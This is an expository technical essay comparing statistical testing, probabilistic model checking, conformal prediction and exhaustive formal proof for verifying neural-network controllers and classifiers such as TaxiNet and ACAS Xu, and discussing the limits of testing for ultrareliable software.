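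### Tools with intervals that were too narrow

The guarantee is only as good as the statistics in the tool, and many tools got them wrong. The usual culprit is the textbook interval

p̂ ± 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

which treats the count as if it followed a bell curve. If nothing has failed, p̂ is zero and so is the width of the interval. Suppose the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and the engineer simulates 1,000 runs. All of them pass 37% of the time, and the tool then reports a failure rate of exactly zero with "95% confidence". The procedure is wrong in at least 37% of cases instead of 5%.

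Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough makes this worse, since a lucky streak produces a narrow interval. Even Clopper-Pearson intervals lose their guarantee when sampling stops this way. Budde and colleagues surveyed tools and found a sound default in five of the eight that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, but in only two of the ten that aim for a given precision.

They also measured these errors for averages, such as the expected cost of a run, on 44 benchmark problems. At a claimed confidence of 95%, the bell-curve interval contained the true value as little as 90.8% of the time, and the interval from the stop-when-narrow rule as little as 72.3%. Averages are especially prone to these errors because an outcome that occurs once in 1,000 runs can dominate the average, and a sample of 500 runs has a 61% chance of missing it.

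For probabilities, Budde and colleagues made a simple repair to their own tool, MODES, which now computes the necessary number of runs in advance from the Clopper-Pearson interval. This has been the default since version 3.1.281. For averages, MODES now uses an inequality that bounds the entire distribution of outcomes and gave intervals 1.72 times narrower on average than Hoeffding's. The inequality applies only when the value being averaged has a known upper limit. Without one, no number of runs can rule out a rare and enormous value, so MODES reports only a lower bound on the average.

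### Computing the probability instead of sampling it

Probabilistic model checking avoids sampling error in its final stage because it calculates the probability of failure instead of estimating it from runs. A tool such as PRISM takes a list of every state the system can be in and the probability of moving from each state to every other. If these probabilities form a matrix M, the entries of Mᴴ are the probabilities of getting from one state to another, including a failure state, in H steps.

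Listing the states is difficult because ten parts with ten states each have ten billion combinations, and a camera image has far more possible values than any tool could list. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the camera and TaxiNet in the model with a table of measured error rates.

Boeing supplied 11,108 labelled images. The researchers divided the aircraft's position into five classes, from far left to far right, and its heading into three, which makes 15 states. They then counted how often TaxiNet confused one class with another. Of 7,035 images in which the aircraft pointed straight ahead, TaxiNet classified 67.5% correctly, 30.4% as pointing left and 2.1% as pointing right.

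The published table is small enough to calculate the probability of one accident sequence by hand. An aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The controller steers right with probability 26.6%, usually because TaxiNet classifies the heading as left. The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right, so it should turn back, but the controller goes straight with probability 19.9%. Near the edge, the controller goes straight again with probability 17.2%, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.9% for the whole sequence. The corresponding accident on the left is more than 100 times less likely because TaxiNet classifies leftward headings much more reliably.

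Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, a set of rules that rejects an image if certain neurons take values associated with past errors. The guard rejected 17.9% of the images, and the system then took another picture. With the error rates for the accepted images, the chance of leaving the taxiway in three moves falls from 0.9% to 0.4%. This assumes that each new picture has an 82.1% chance of passing, regardless of why the last one was rejected, but in fog the next picture would probably be rejected too.

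PRISM analysed a horizon of 30 steps in under a tenth of a second. Its answer is exact for the table, but the table comes from a sample of images. For example, TaxiNet never placed an aircraft on the left in the 629 images taken from the far right, yet by the rule of three the true rate could be almost 0.5%. To account for this uncertainty, Păsăreanu and colleagues used FACT, a tool that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the final probability. In two hours, FACT could handle a horizon setting of at most four, which allows three moves. Even for that, the researchers had to leave out confusions that never occurred in the data, although this made little difference in the one case they could compare.

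Another weakness of the table, besides sampling error, is that it combines images taken in different lighting. The model draws a new error at every step, as if the lighting could change between one picture and the next. Watson and colleagues made separate tables for bright and dark images. In the dark, TaxiNet judged the heading correctly only 53.87% of the time. The researchers then calculated the failure probability for two consecutive stretches of 20 steps, taking the worst case over all starting conditions in which the aircraft is centred and straight with at least 90% probability.

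| Lighting in the two stretches | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

The combined table overstates the risk in bright light by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half. None of these figures has a confidence interval, but sampling error is unlikely to explain differences this large.

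### Choices that have no probability

Nobody has a probability for the order in which an aircraft will meet bright and dark stretches, what another driver will do, or which of several permitted commands a pilot will give. Computer scientists call such open choices nondeterminism. A simulation has to make these choices, and its result depends on how it makes them. If it picks bright or dark with equal probability for each stretch, the failure probability is at most 0.32, the average of the four orders in the table. For an airport that operates at night, the figure is 0.551.

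Watson and colleagues conclude that statistical model checking does not suit models with nondeterminism. They offer a rule for bounding the probability of failure. Suppose that, from any starting state that meets a certain condition, every type of stretch fails with probability at most ε, and the aircraft meets the condition again if it survives. Then k stretches in any order, starting from such a state, fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. This bound is safe but can be well above the true worst case.

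*Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) handles open choices and measurement error together. Each entry in its table of error rates is a confidence interval instead of a single number. The model checker searches every way of making the choices and every set of rates inside the intervals, and returns the lowest probability of safety. The intervals also allow for differences within a class, since an aircraft at the edge of the "right" band may be harder to place than one in the middle. In tests on a simulated car's emergency braking, the estimates did not overstate the probability of safety, while those from simpler models did.

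Sampling remains the better choice when the system is too complicated to reduce to a table and we can assign credible probabilities to everything that influences it.

### Controllers with memory

A recurrent network carries a hidden state from one step to the next. This state is a list of numbers that summarises the network's inputs so far, so the same image can lead to different actions. Simulating whole runs automatically accounts for this, because each run builds up its own hidden state.

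Sampling whole runs is less convenient when an engineer wants to know how a controller behaves in a particular situation that few runs reach. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* fixes the situation and samples hidden states instead of runs. Most combinations of values in a hidden state could never arise from a real history, so the method first trains a classifier on hidden states recorded during training and discards samples that look impossible. For a controller that has to avoid obstacles on a 4 × 4 grid, sampling gave a violation rate of 23.87% without the classifier and 1.42% with it, close to the 1.44% from an exhaustive calculation. On an 8 × 8 grid, the exhaustive calculation took over 17 minutes and sampling took about 0.02 seconds. On a 16 × 16 grid, the exhaustive calculation did not finish in 45 minutes.

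For the largest grid, the estimate is 0.79% with an error allowance of 2.61 percentage points, so the method supports only the claim that the rate is at most 3.4%. The method draws hidden states uniformly, so a state that arises once in a million runs has the same weight as one that arises in every run. Only simulated runs weight states by how often they occur, so these percentages are not failure rates in use.

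### Conformal prediction: a limit that the next run will probably respect

The methods so far count violations of a fixed limit. Conformal prediction starts from the runs and finds a limit. The engineer gives each run a score, such as the greatest distance from the centreline that the aircraft reached. With K runs and an allowed miss rate of ε, the limit is the score in position

⌈(K + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

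when the scores are in increasing order (the brackets mean "round up"). For 999 runs and a miss rate of 1%, it is the 990th. The next run is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990. If the 990th score is below 8 metres, the next run will stay on the taxiway with at least that probability.

Lindemann and colleagues value the method because it makes no assumptions about the network or the shape of the distribution. It needs 999 runs for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 4,603 for the zero-failure rule at 99% confidence, but it gives a weaker guarantee. This miss rate is an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the engineer might have drawn. For about 37% of those sets, later runs will exceed the limit more often than 1 time in 1,000.

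*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the perception network's error. It then uses known equations of motion and a known controller to calculate every state the system could reach while the errors stay within bounds. The guarantee covers a single step or a whole run, depending on which error the conformal score measures. A bound that holds 99% of the time at each step could fail somewhere in up to 40% of 40-step runs. Reducing this to 1% by tightening each step requires a miss rate of 0.025% per step and at least 3,999 calibration examples. If the score is the largest error in an entire run, 99 calibration runs are enough to reach 1%.

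Engineers can also use the measured errors while the system runs. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) replaces the network's single estimate of the aircraft's state with a set of candidates chosen to contain the true state with high probability. A shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions, then uses the whole set. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) keeps the single estimate but gives the shield an interval for each of TaxiNet's confusion rates, calculated from the number of images used to measure that rate.

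All of these guarantees require the next run to come from the same source as the calibration runs. A new controller breaks this condition even if the network is unchanged, because it takes the aircraft to different places, where the camera records different images. A change in the light also breaks it, so a limit calibrated on bright days is not guaranteed to hold on a taxiway at dusk. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) therefore addresses this problem separately. Its method builds a model of perception from sample runs, derives a safety guarantee from that model, and then uses data from the place of deployment to check whether the guarantee still applies there.

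## The case for exhaustive proof: every input covered, at a cost that can grow exponentially

Defenders of exhaustive proof want evidence that holds regardless of where the inputs come from. Every guarantee from sampling depends on that source, but a proof holds for every input in the set it covers, whether the input arises by chance or an opponent chooses it. Huang and colleagues call this a Boolean guarantee, meaning that the answer is either "the property holds" or a counterexample, with no error tolerance.

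Proof is also better suited than statistical testing to long runs, where a small risk at each step adds up. If a property holds for every input in the set, it holds at every step as long as the inputs stay in that set, even when consecutive camera images are very similar.

Unlike a test set, a property can also be reused without weakening the evidence. A team can check the same property on every version of its network, and can even train the network specifically to satisfy it, because a proof covers every input in the set, including any on which a memorised answer could fail.

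### A spike that sampling misses

A network with one input and three ReLUs is enough to see the difference:

t(x) = ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − h) + ReLU(x − a − 2h).

The output is zero until x reaches a. It then climbs to h at x = a + h, falls back to zero at x = a + 2h and stays there. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, the spike fits inside that range, and the property requires t(x) to stay below h/2. The network violates the property from x = a + h/2 to x = a + 3h/2, an interval of width h. If x is uniformly distributed, the failure probability is h.

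With h = 10⁻⁶, a tester needs about 3 million draws for a 95% chance of hitting the interval at least once. A test of 4,603 draws would miss the spike 99.5% of the time, but it would still support the correct claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻³.

A verifier works from the formula instead. Each ReLU is either active, passing its input on unchanged, or inactive, outputting zero. Three units have eight combinations of these states, but these three switch on in order as x grows, so only four can occur. In each, t is a straight line.

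| Range of x | Active units | t(x) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to a | none | 0 | 0 |
| a to a + h | first | x − a | h |
| a + h to a + 2h | first and second | a + 2h − x | h |
| from a + 2h | all three | 0 | 0 |

A straight line is highest at one end of its range, so the check takes a few subtractions. The verifier finds that t reaches h and returns x = a + h as a counterexample. If the engineer had required only that t(x) be at most h, the same four checks would have proved it for every x. Shrinking h to 10⁻¹² raises the number of draws to 3 trillion, but the number of pieces stays at four.

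Real networks have far more than three units, and the number of pieces can grow much faster than the number of units.

### Bound, split, repeat

Once we fix every ReLU as active or inactive, the network is a linear function. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can then find its extreme values quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

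Complete verifiers therefore use branch-and-bound, which disposes of most combinations without looking at them individually:

1. Compute a range that is certain to contain the output for every input in the set.
2. If the whole range satisfies the property, the proof is finished.
3. Otherwise, run the network on some promising inputs. If one violates the property, return it.
4. If none does, choose a ReLU that could still be either active or inactive, split the problem into those two cases, and go back to step 1 for each.

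We can see this with the spike, using a = 0.3 and the property "t(x) is at most h". The method that takes the least computation to get a range is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each operation. The first and third terms can each reach almost 0.7 and the middle term can be zero, so the upper limit for t is about 1.4. With h = 10⁻⁶, that is more than a million times the true maximum. The limit is too high because the calculation uses the worst value of each term separately, although all three depend on the same x.

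So the verifier splits on the first unit. If that unit is inactive, then x is at most 0.3, so the other two units must also be inactive and t is zero. If it is active, the range is still too wide, so the verifier splits on the second unit. If the second unit is inactive, then x lies between a and a + h, and t can't exceed h. If it is active, the verifier splits on the third unit, which gives the last two rows of the table. The proof is then complete, after three splits and four cases.

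Deciding one unit often settles several others, as the first split did here. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found in *Reluplex* that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter limits had often fixed all the rest. Their verifier also delays splitting by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairing the mismatch. It splits on a unit only after five such repairs.

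Later tools are faster mainly because they compute tighter ranges. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the winner, α,β-CROWN, which runs on a graphics processor. It bounds each unit by linear functions instead of fixed intervals, which preserves part of the dependence on the input from layer to layer. Some programs, called incomplete verifiers, compute ranges but never split. They need much less computation, but when the range is too wide they can only return "unknown".

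### What NP-completeness rules out

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can violate a linear property is NP-complete, which bears on how much splitting a verifier can avoid. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each containing three items that are either true-or-false variables or their negations. The question is whether some assignment of values to the variables makes at least one item true in every clause.

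Write "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. For a clause with items q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if any item is true and 0 if none is. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The last layer adds up the y values of all m clauses, and the sum reaches m only if a single assignment satisfies every clause. (Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) Anyone who can decide whether this output can reach m has solved the 3-SAT problem. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on 3-SAT and on every other problem in NP, and most computer scientists think no such program exists.

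An engineer therefore can't count on getting an answer within a fixed time, and better software is unlikely to remove every hard case. But the theorem concerns only the worst case. A network trained to steer aircraft may be easier to verify than one that encodes a logic puzzle, and a verifier may not have to go through all 2ⁿ combinations.

The number of units is also a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that more of its units could be either active or inactive. The rewritten network computes the same function, so the property still holds, but it is harder to prove.

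How a network is trained also affects whether its robustness can be proved. In adversarial training, developers train the network on the most damaging small input changes that an attack can find. The trained network resists attacks well in practice, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) notes that verifiers can't prove this resistance in a reasonable time. Certified training instead lowers a computed bound on the worst case, often the crude bound from interval arithmetic. This produces networks that verifiers can handle, but they are significantly less accurate on unaltered inputs. De Palma's method recovers some of that accuracy by training the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one.

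### The ACAS Xu proofs

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds as inputs, and scores five possible advisories, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

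Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. If all of them were independent and free of failures, the rule of three would support a failure rate of at most 2 in a million at 95% confidence. Katz and colleagues wanted to rule out wrong advice entirely within stated regions. The table lists seven of their ten properties, with two combined in one row. The times are totals for the networks on which the verifier reached an answer.

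| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: score of "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours |
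| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 hours |

For the property in the top row, the verifier made about 37,000 splits per proved network, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Each proof still took 2.7 hours on average.

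The 35 networks that violated the second property did so because they were strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice. The researchers judged this bias acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than the networks. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already revealed, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

These were major results for 2017, since earlier dedicated tools could handle only networks about a tenth of the size. Rounding errors kept the proofs from being strictly rigorous. The proofs also establish only what advice the network gives in a region. Whether an aircraft following that advice will avoid a collision also depends on how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

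### What verifiers can handle now

Developers of verifiers compare their tools every year in the VNN-COMP competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The next year's competition had 11 teams and 30 benchmarks, with 553 networks and 3,618 queries. Its time limits add up to 147.5 hours, an average of about two and a half minutes per query. Most of the tools ran on a cloud machine with a single graphics processor.

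The benchmarks range from networks with about a hundred parameters to one with 138 million. A selection gives an idea of the trade-off between the size of the network and the breadth of the claim:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Set of inputs | Time limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole bounded state space | about 90 seconds on average |
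| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | regions of encounters | 116 seconds |
| Taxiing controller with image generator | 203,000 | 4 | regions of positions and image conditions | 15 minutes on average |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | slight changes to one photograph | 100 seconds |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | slight changes to one photograph | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | changes to one or more pixels of one photograph | 20 minutes on average |

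The clearest figures on how often a verifier finishes within its time limit come from six image classifiers produced by certified training. α,β-CROWN ran 10,000 queries on each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It resolved 95% of the 60,000 queries and left 2,994 open. Most of the networks had few open queries, but for one network 14.3% were left open.

Undecided cases make it hard to compare networks. Two of the six networks classify small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and the proofs must cover changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness scale. For the wider network, 60.3% of the photographs are proven robust and another 14.3% are undecided, so the true robust share is between 60.3% and 74.6%. For the narrower network, it is between 66.0% and 72.6%. Because these ranges overlap, we can't tell which network is more robust, even after up to 1,000 seconds on each photograph.

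Success rates on competition benchmarks can understate or overstate how well exhaustive proof works in ordinary use. Those who propose image benchmarks often discard the queries that simple range calculations can already prove, which makes the remaining set harder than ordinary work. But they also often simplify the networks. The transformers in the table have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of photographs correctly, and the benchmark for the object detector YOLO uses a much smaller network for most of the image processing.

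### From one photograph to all inputs in use

Most of the image proofs concern local robustness around one chosen photograph. De Palma describes how a verifier checks this by calculating the smallest margin by which the correct class beats each of the others over all permitted changes. If all these margins are positive, no permitted change can alter the answer.

Such a set is too large to test in full, but it is a tiny fraction of all possible inputs. The transformer benchmark allows each of 3,072 colour values to change by 1/255, which is one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Each value can go up, go down or stay the same, so a single proof covers as many as 10¹⁴⁶⁵ different images. There are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of that size, and the ones covered by the proof all look like the same photograph. The MetaRoom benchmark covers similarly small changes in camera position,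 with example ranges of a hundredth of a millimetre of movement and 0.00025 degrees of rotation.

Proving a property over a wider set of inputs takes much longer. Katz and colleagues measured this on one ACAS Xu network around five chosen input points. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01, 22 minutes at 0.05 and four hours at 0.1. They also tried to prove global robustness, which means that any two nearby points anywhere in the input space produce similar outputs. That proof uses two copies of the network side by side and is not limited to a small region, and they completed it only for small networks.

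Developers usually report how many test images have a proof around them. The narrower CIFAR-10 network classifies 83.5% of the test photographs correctly and has a proof for 66.0%. Each proof is exact for its own photograph, but the claim that about 66% of new photographs would also have one is statistical. It assumes that new photographs resemble the test set, and with 10,000 test photographs its margin of error is about one percentage point. For changes of up to 8/255, the same design classifies 57.2% correctly and has proofs for 35.5%.

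For components with few inputs, a proof can cover much more of what happens in use. The competition's controller certificates have two to six inputs, and the verifier checks each property over the whole bounded state space, including the requirement that the system can't leave the safe region once inside. The proof relies on the model of the system's motion that its developers built into the network, so it applies to the real system only to the extent that the model is accurate.

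An image generator can extend this approach to controllers that use cameras. In the taxiing benchmark, the developers attached the controller to a network that generates a runway image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings. A verifier can then cover every image the network can generate within a range of positions, using four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. The proof covers only those images, so it excludes wet tarmac if the network never generates it.

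### The dispute over formal guarantees for advanced AI

Some researchers want to extend proof to the most capable AI systems. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that provable safety is the only path to general AI that people can control. David Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a formal statement of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves that the AI system is safe according to the model.

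Critics mainly object that a proof is about a symbolic model, so it holds in the world only as far as the model describes the world correctly. Engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software of the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the atmosphere, the parachute or the ground. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of that risk.

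Safety is even harder to prove in biology. Advocates of formal guarantees hope for DNA-making machines with a proof that they can't make anything harmful. Critics think that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single, deliberately simple cell covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even with a proof about the machine's design, someone would still have to check that the physical machine matches it.

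Defenders of the proposals reply that critics have attacked a much more ambitious claim than the proposals make. Dalrymple and colleagues give narrower examples: a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, a computer that only people with the right credentials can log in to, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or until a set date. The synthesiser could check orders against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating a body.

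The reply is convincing for these examples, but it reduces what a proof would achieve. A list protects only against the pathogens on it, just as local robustness protects only against small changes to one picture. The proposals also include sensors that erase a device's secret keys if anyone tampers with it. These would help to show that a machine still matches its design, but engineers would have to test whether a sensor detects every kind of tampering, because that depends on a physical object.

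AI may make the proofs themselves easier to obtain, and the critics largely accept this. For example, Ladner and colleagues report that second place in the 2026 competition went to vibecheck, a verifier that its developers created in two months with an AI coding tool, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. A better verifier helps once the model and the definition of harm exist, but it does not supply either of them.

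In the preprint *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026), an independent researcher, tries to settle the dispute with a theorem. "Alignment" here means that an AI system behaves as intended. Agarwal argues that no procedure for certifying alignment over all possible inputs can meet three conditions at once: it never certifies a bad system, never rejects a good one, and always finishes in a reasonable time. Part of the argument rests on the NP-completeness result. For systems that can carry out any computation, alignment is undecidable, meaning that no program can correctly determine it in every case. Agarwal concedes that this undecidability does not apply to deployed language models, which have limited memory and numerical precision.

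The other part of the argument is weaker. Agarwal considers a system that outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold, and calls it aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a finite set of queries could miss the difference. But a verifier can read the threshold directly, as it reads the weights of a network, and answer at once. Even a tester who can only run the system has a 95% chance of drawing an input in that range with 149 uniform random draws. The argument therefore limits procedures that can only query a system at points chosen in advance, and leaves open what a verifier can prove from the weights.

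## The case for proof only where failures are too rare to sample

The cost of sampling depends on how low a failure rate the engineer wants to confirm, while the cost of a proof depends mostly on the network. This suggests a division of labour: test wherever tests can settle the matter, and attempt a proof only for failures too rare to turn up in any affordable test. Set out as premises and conclusion, the argument is:

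1. If a failure is common enough for an affordable number of tests to reveal it, sampling shows whether its rate is acceptable, at less cost than a proof.
2. If a failure does little harm, or is so rare that it will almost certainly never happen in use, ruling it out adds nothing useful to safety.
3. A proof therefore adds safety only where a failure is too rare for tests to reveal but still unacceptable.

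None of the authors discussed here states the whole argument. Webb and colleagues come closest, writing that for many uses, if not most, full formal verification is "neither necessary nor realistically achievable", but they don't say that engineers should reserve it for the remaining uses. The evidence on the limits of testing comes mainly from 1990s work on ordinary software, whose authors did not conclude that engineers should use proof beyond those limits. That conclusion also assumes that someone can produce the proof.

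### Rare failures that still matter

Whether a failure rate matters depends on how much the component will be used. The best-known strict requirement, from civil aviation, is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. (The figure implies 100 million flying hours, or about nine hours a day for each aircraft.) Each aircraft is also likely to have many other systems that could cause a catastrophe.

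We can turn this into a number of tests. Let N be the number of inputs that all copies of the component will meet in service, and r the expected number of failures that we are willing to accept over that time. The failure probability p must then be at most r/N. By the rule of three, confirming this at 95% confidence takes

3N / r

tests without a failure. With r = 0.1, the engineer needs thirty times as many tests as the number of inputs the whole fleet will ever meet. For a single machine that handles ten inputs a second for 1,000 hours, that is about a billion tests. For the fleet of aircraft, it is about 10¹⁴.

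So tests can confirm such a requirement only if they run far faster than the system does in use, or on far more machines.

### How long the tests take

At NASA's Langley Research Center, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out what happens when tests run at the same speed as the system. They call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10⁷ hours. Their example is a computer that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the mean time to a failure is

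10 / (−ln(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

or 1.14 million years. With ten units on test at once, the engineers would wait 114,155 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli thought that the expense of such systems would rarely allow more than ten. A single failure also gives a very imprecise estimate of the rate, so a satisfactory test would take longer still.

Their requirement can also be stated per input. A flight-control computer handles ten inputs a second or more, so a ten-hour mission has at least 360,000 of them. Dividing 10⁻⁹ by 360,000 gives a permitted failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input.

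Systems that receive inputs rarely can avoid this problem. If a system receives one input an hour and a test takes a tenth of a second, each hour of testing covers 36,000 hours of use. The middle column below gives Butler and Finelli's figures for the average time to the first failure, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission in every row. The last column repeats the calculation for a tiny neural network with six inputs and about 60 units, on which Webb and colleagues ran 10¹⁰ tests in about three minutes, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ seconds per test.

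| Inputs in use | 0.1 seconds per test | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ seconds per test |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years | 75 days |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years | 7.5 days |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years | 3 hours |
| 1 an hour | 32 years | 3 minutes |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years | 7.5 seconds |

Butler and Finelli did not expect fast tests to help much in practice. The designers of a flight-control system can't choose to give it fewer inputs, and slower systems usually do more computation per input. Someone also has to check that each output is correct, which may take longer than producing it.

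These objections are weaker for a small network with a formal property, because a computer can run millions of inputs through it in parallel and check each output with one or two comparisons. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵, an engineer needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ tests without a failure. These would take about 225 days on the tiny network, compared with over three million years if each test took a tenth of a second and they ran one at a time.

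The shortcut works because each test can be run on its own. If the requirement concerns whole flights, the engineer has to simulate them, and the simulator's speed limits how fast tests can run. A large image network is also too slow, since the same number of tests would take 2.4 million years at the 70.9 milliseconds per test quoted in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*.

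### Attempts to manage with fewer tests

Littlewood and Strigini looked at what an observer can reasonably believe after a test without failures. They treat the unknown failure rate as a matter of belief and update it with Bayes' theorem. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the system, the probability that it will run for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

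After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million. To have even odds of surviving another 10⁹ hours, it must first run for 10⁹ hours without a failure. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants even odds of a million must already have believed, before the test, that the system would last that long.

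That belief needs other evidence, which might come from the record of debugging. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failure rates of successive versions of a program and extrapolate from it. Butler and Finelli applied one to data from an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. On the fitted curve, each repair divides the failure probability by about four, so 23 repairs would bring it below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. But the last of those 23 faults would be so rare that finding it would take 340,000 years at a tenth of a second per test. For the six programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

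The returns from testing diminish because common faults show up first. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) presents data from a command and control system that ran for about five minutes between failures after 40 failures and nearly two hours of testing. After 130 failures and 21 hours, it still ran for only 18 minutes between failures. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each have appeared roughly once in 5,000 years of operation. No tester would find a particular one of these, but a thousand of them together would cause a failure every five years. Sampling can measure this combined rate even when it cannot find most of the individual faults.

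A second approach is redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, each version fails on one input in a million, and the system takes a majority vote. If the versions fail independently, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input a second, the system then fails at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, although testers only had to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per input for each version. Without independence, the system's rate could be as high as 10⁻² per hour.

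Experiments have contradicted the assumption that failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more shared failures than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everybody. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* found the same tendency in image classifiers. Testers also cannot confirm independence in a case where it would matter. If single versions fail once in 10⁵ hours and two fail together once in 10⁷, a 100-year test has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The testers might then assume independence and claim a system failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is over 300 times higher.

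The quality of the development process is even weaker evidence. If a method has produced n ultrareliable systems in n attempts, and we had no opinion of it beforehand, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has an 8% chance of falling short. Establishing that the first ten were ultrareliable would also take a very long record of use.

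Butler and Finelli saw two unappealing options: relax the requirements or stop trying to confirm them by experiment. They mention formal verification as an alternative to redundancy, but add that no experiment could show which of the two produces better ultrareliable software. The argument for proof requires a broader conclusion than theirs, because they showed that statistical evidence is unavailable when failures are too rare to sample but left open whether a proof could replace it.

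### No fixed limit

The lowest failure probability an engineer can confirm depends on the system, the available evidence, what is generally known about systems of that type, and how much testing the budget allows. Other writers have often taken Littlewood and Strigini to mean that nobody can confirm a probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they deny having set any such limit and call it absurd to apply one limit to every system.

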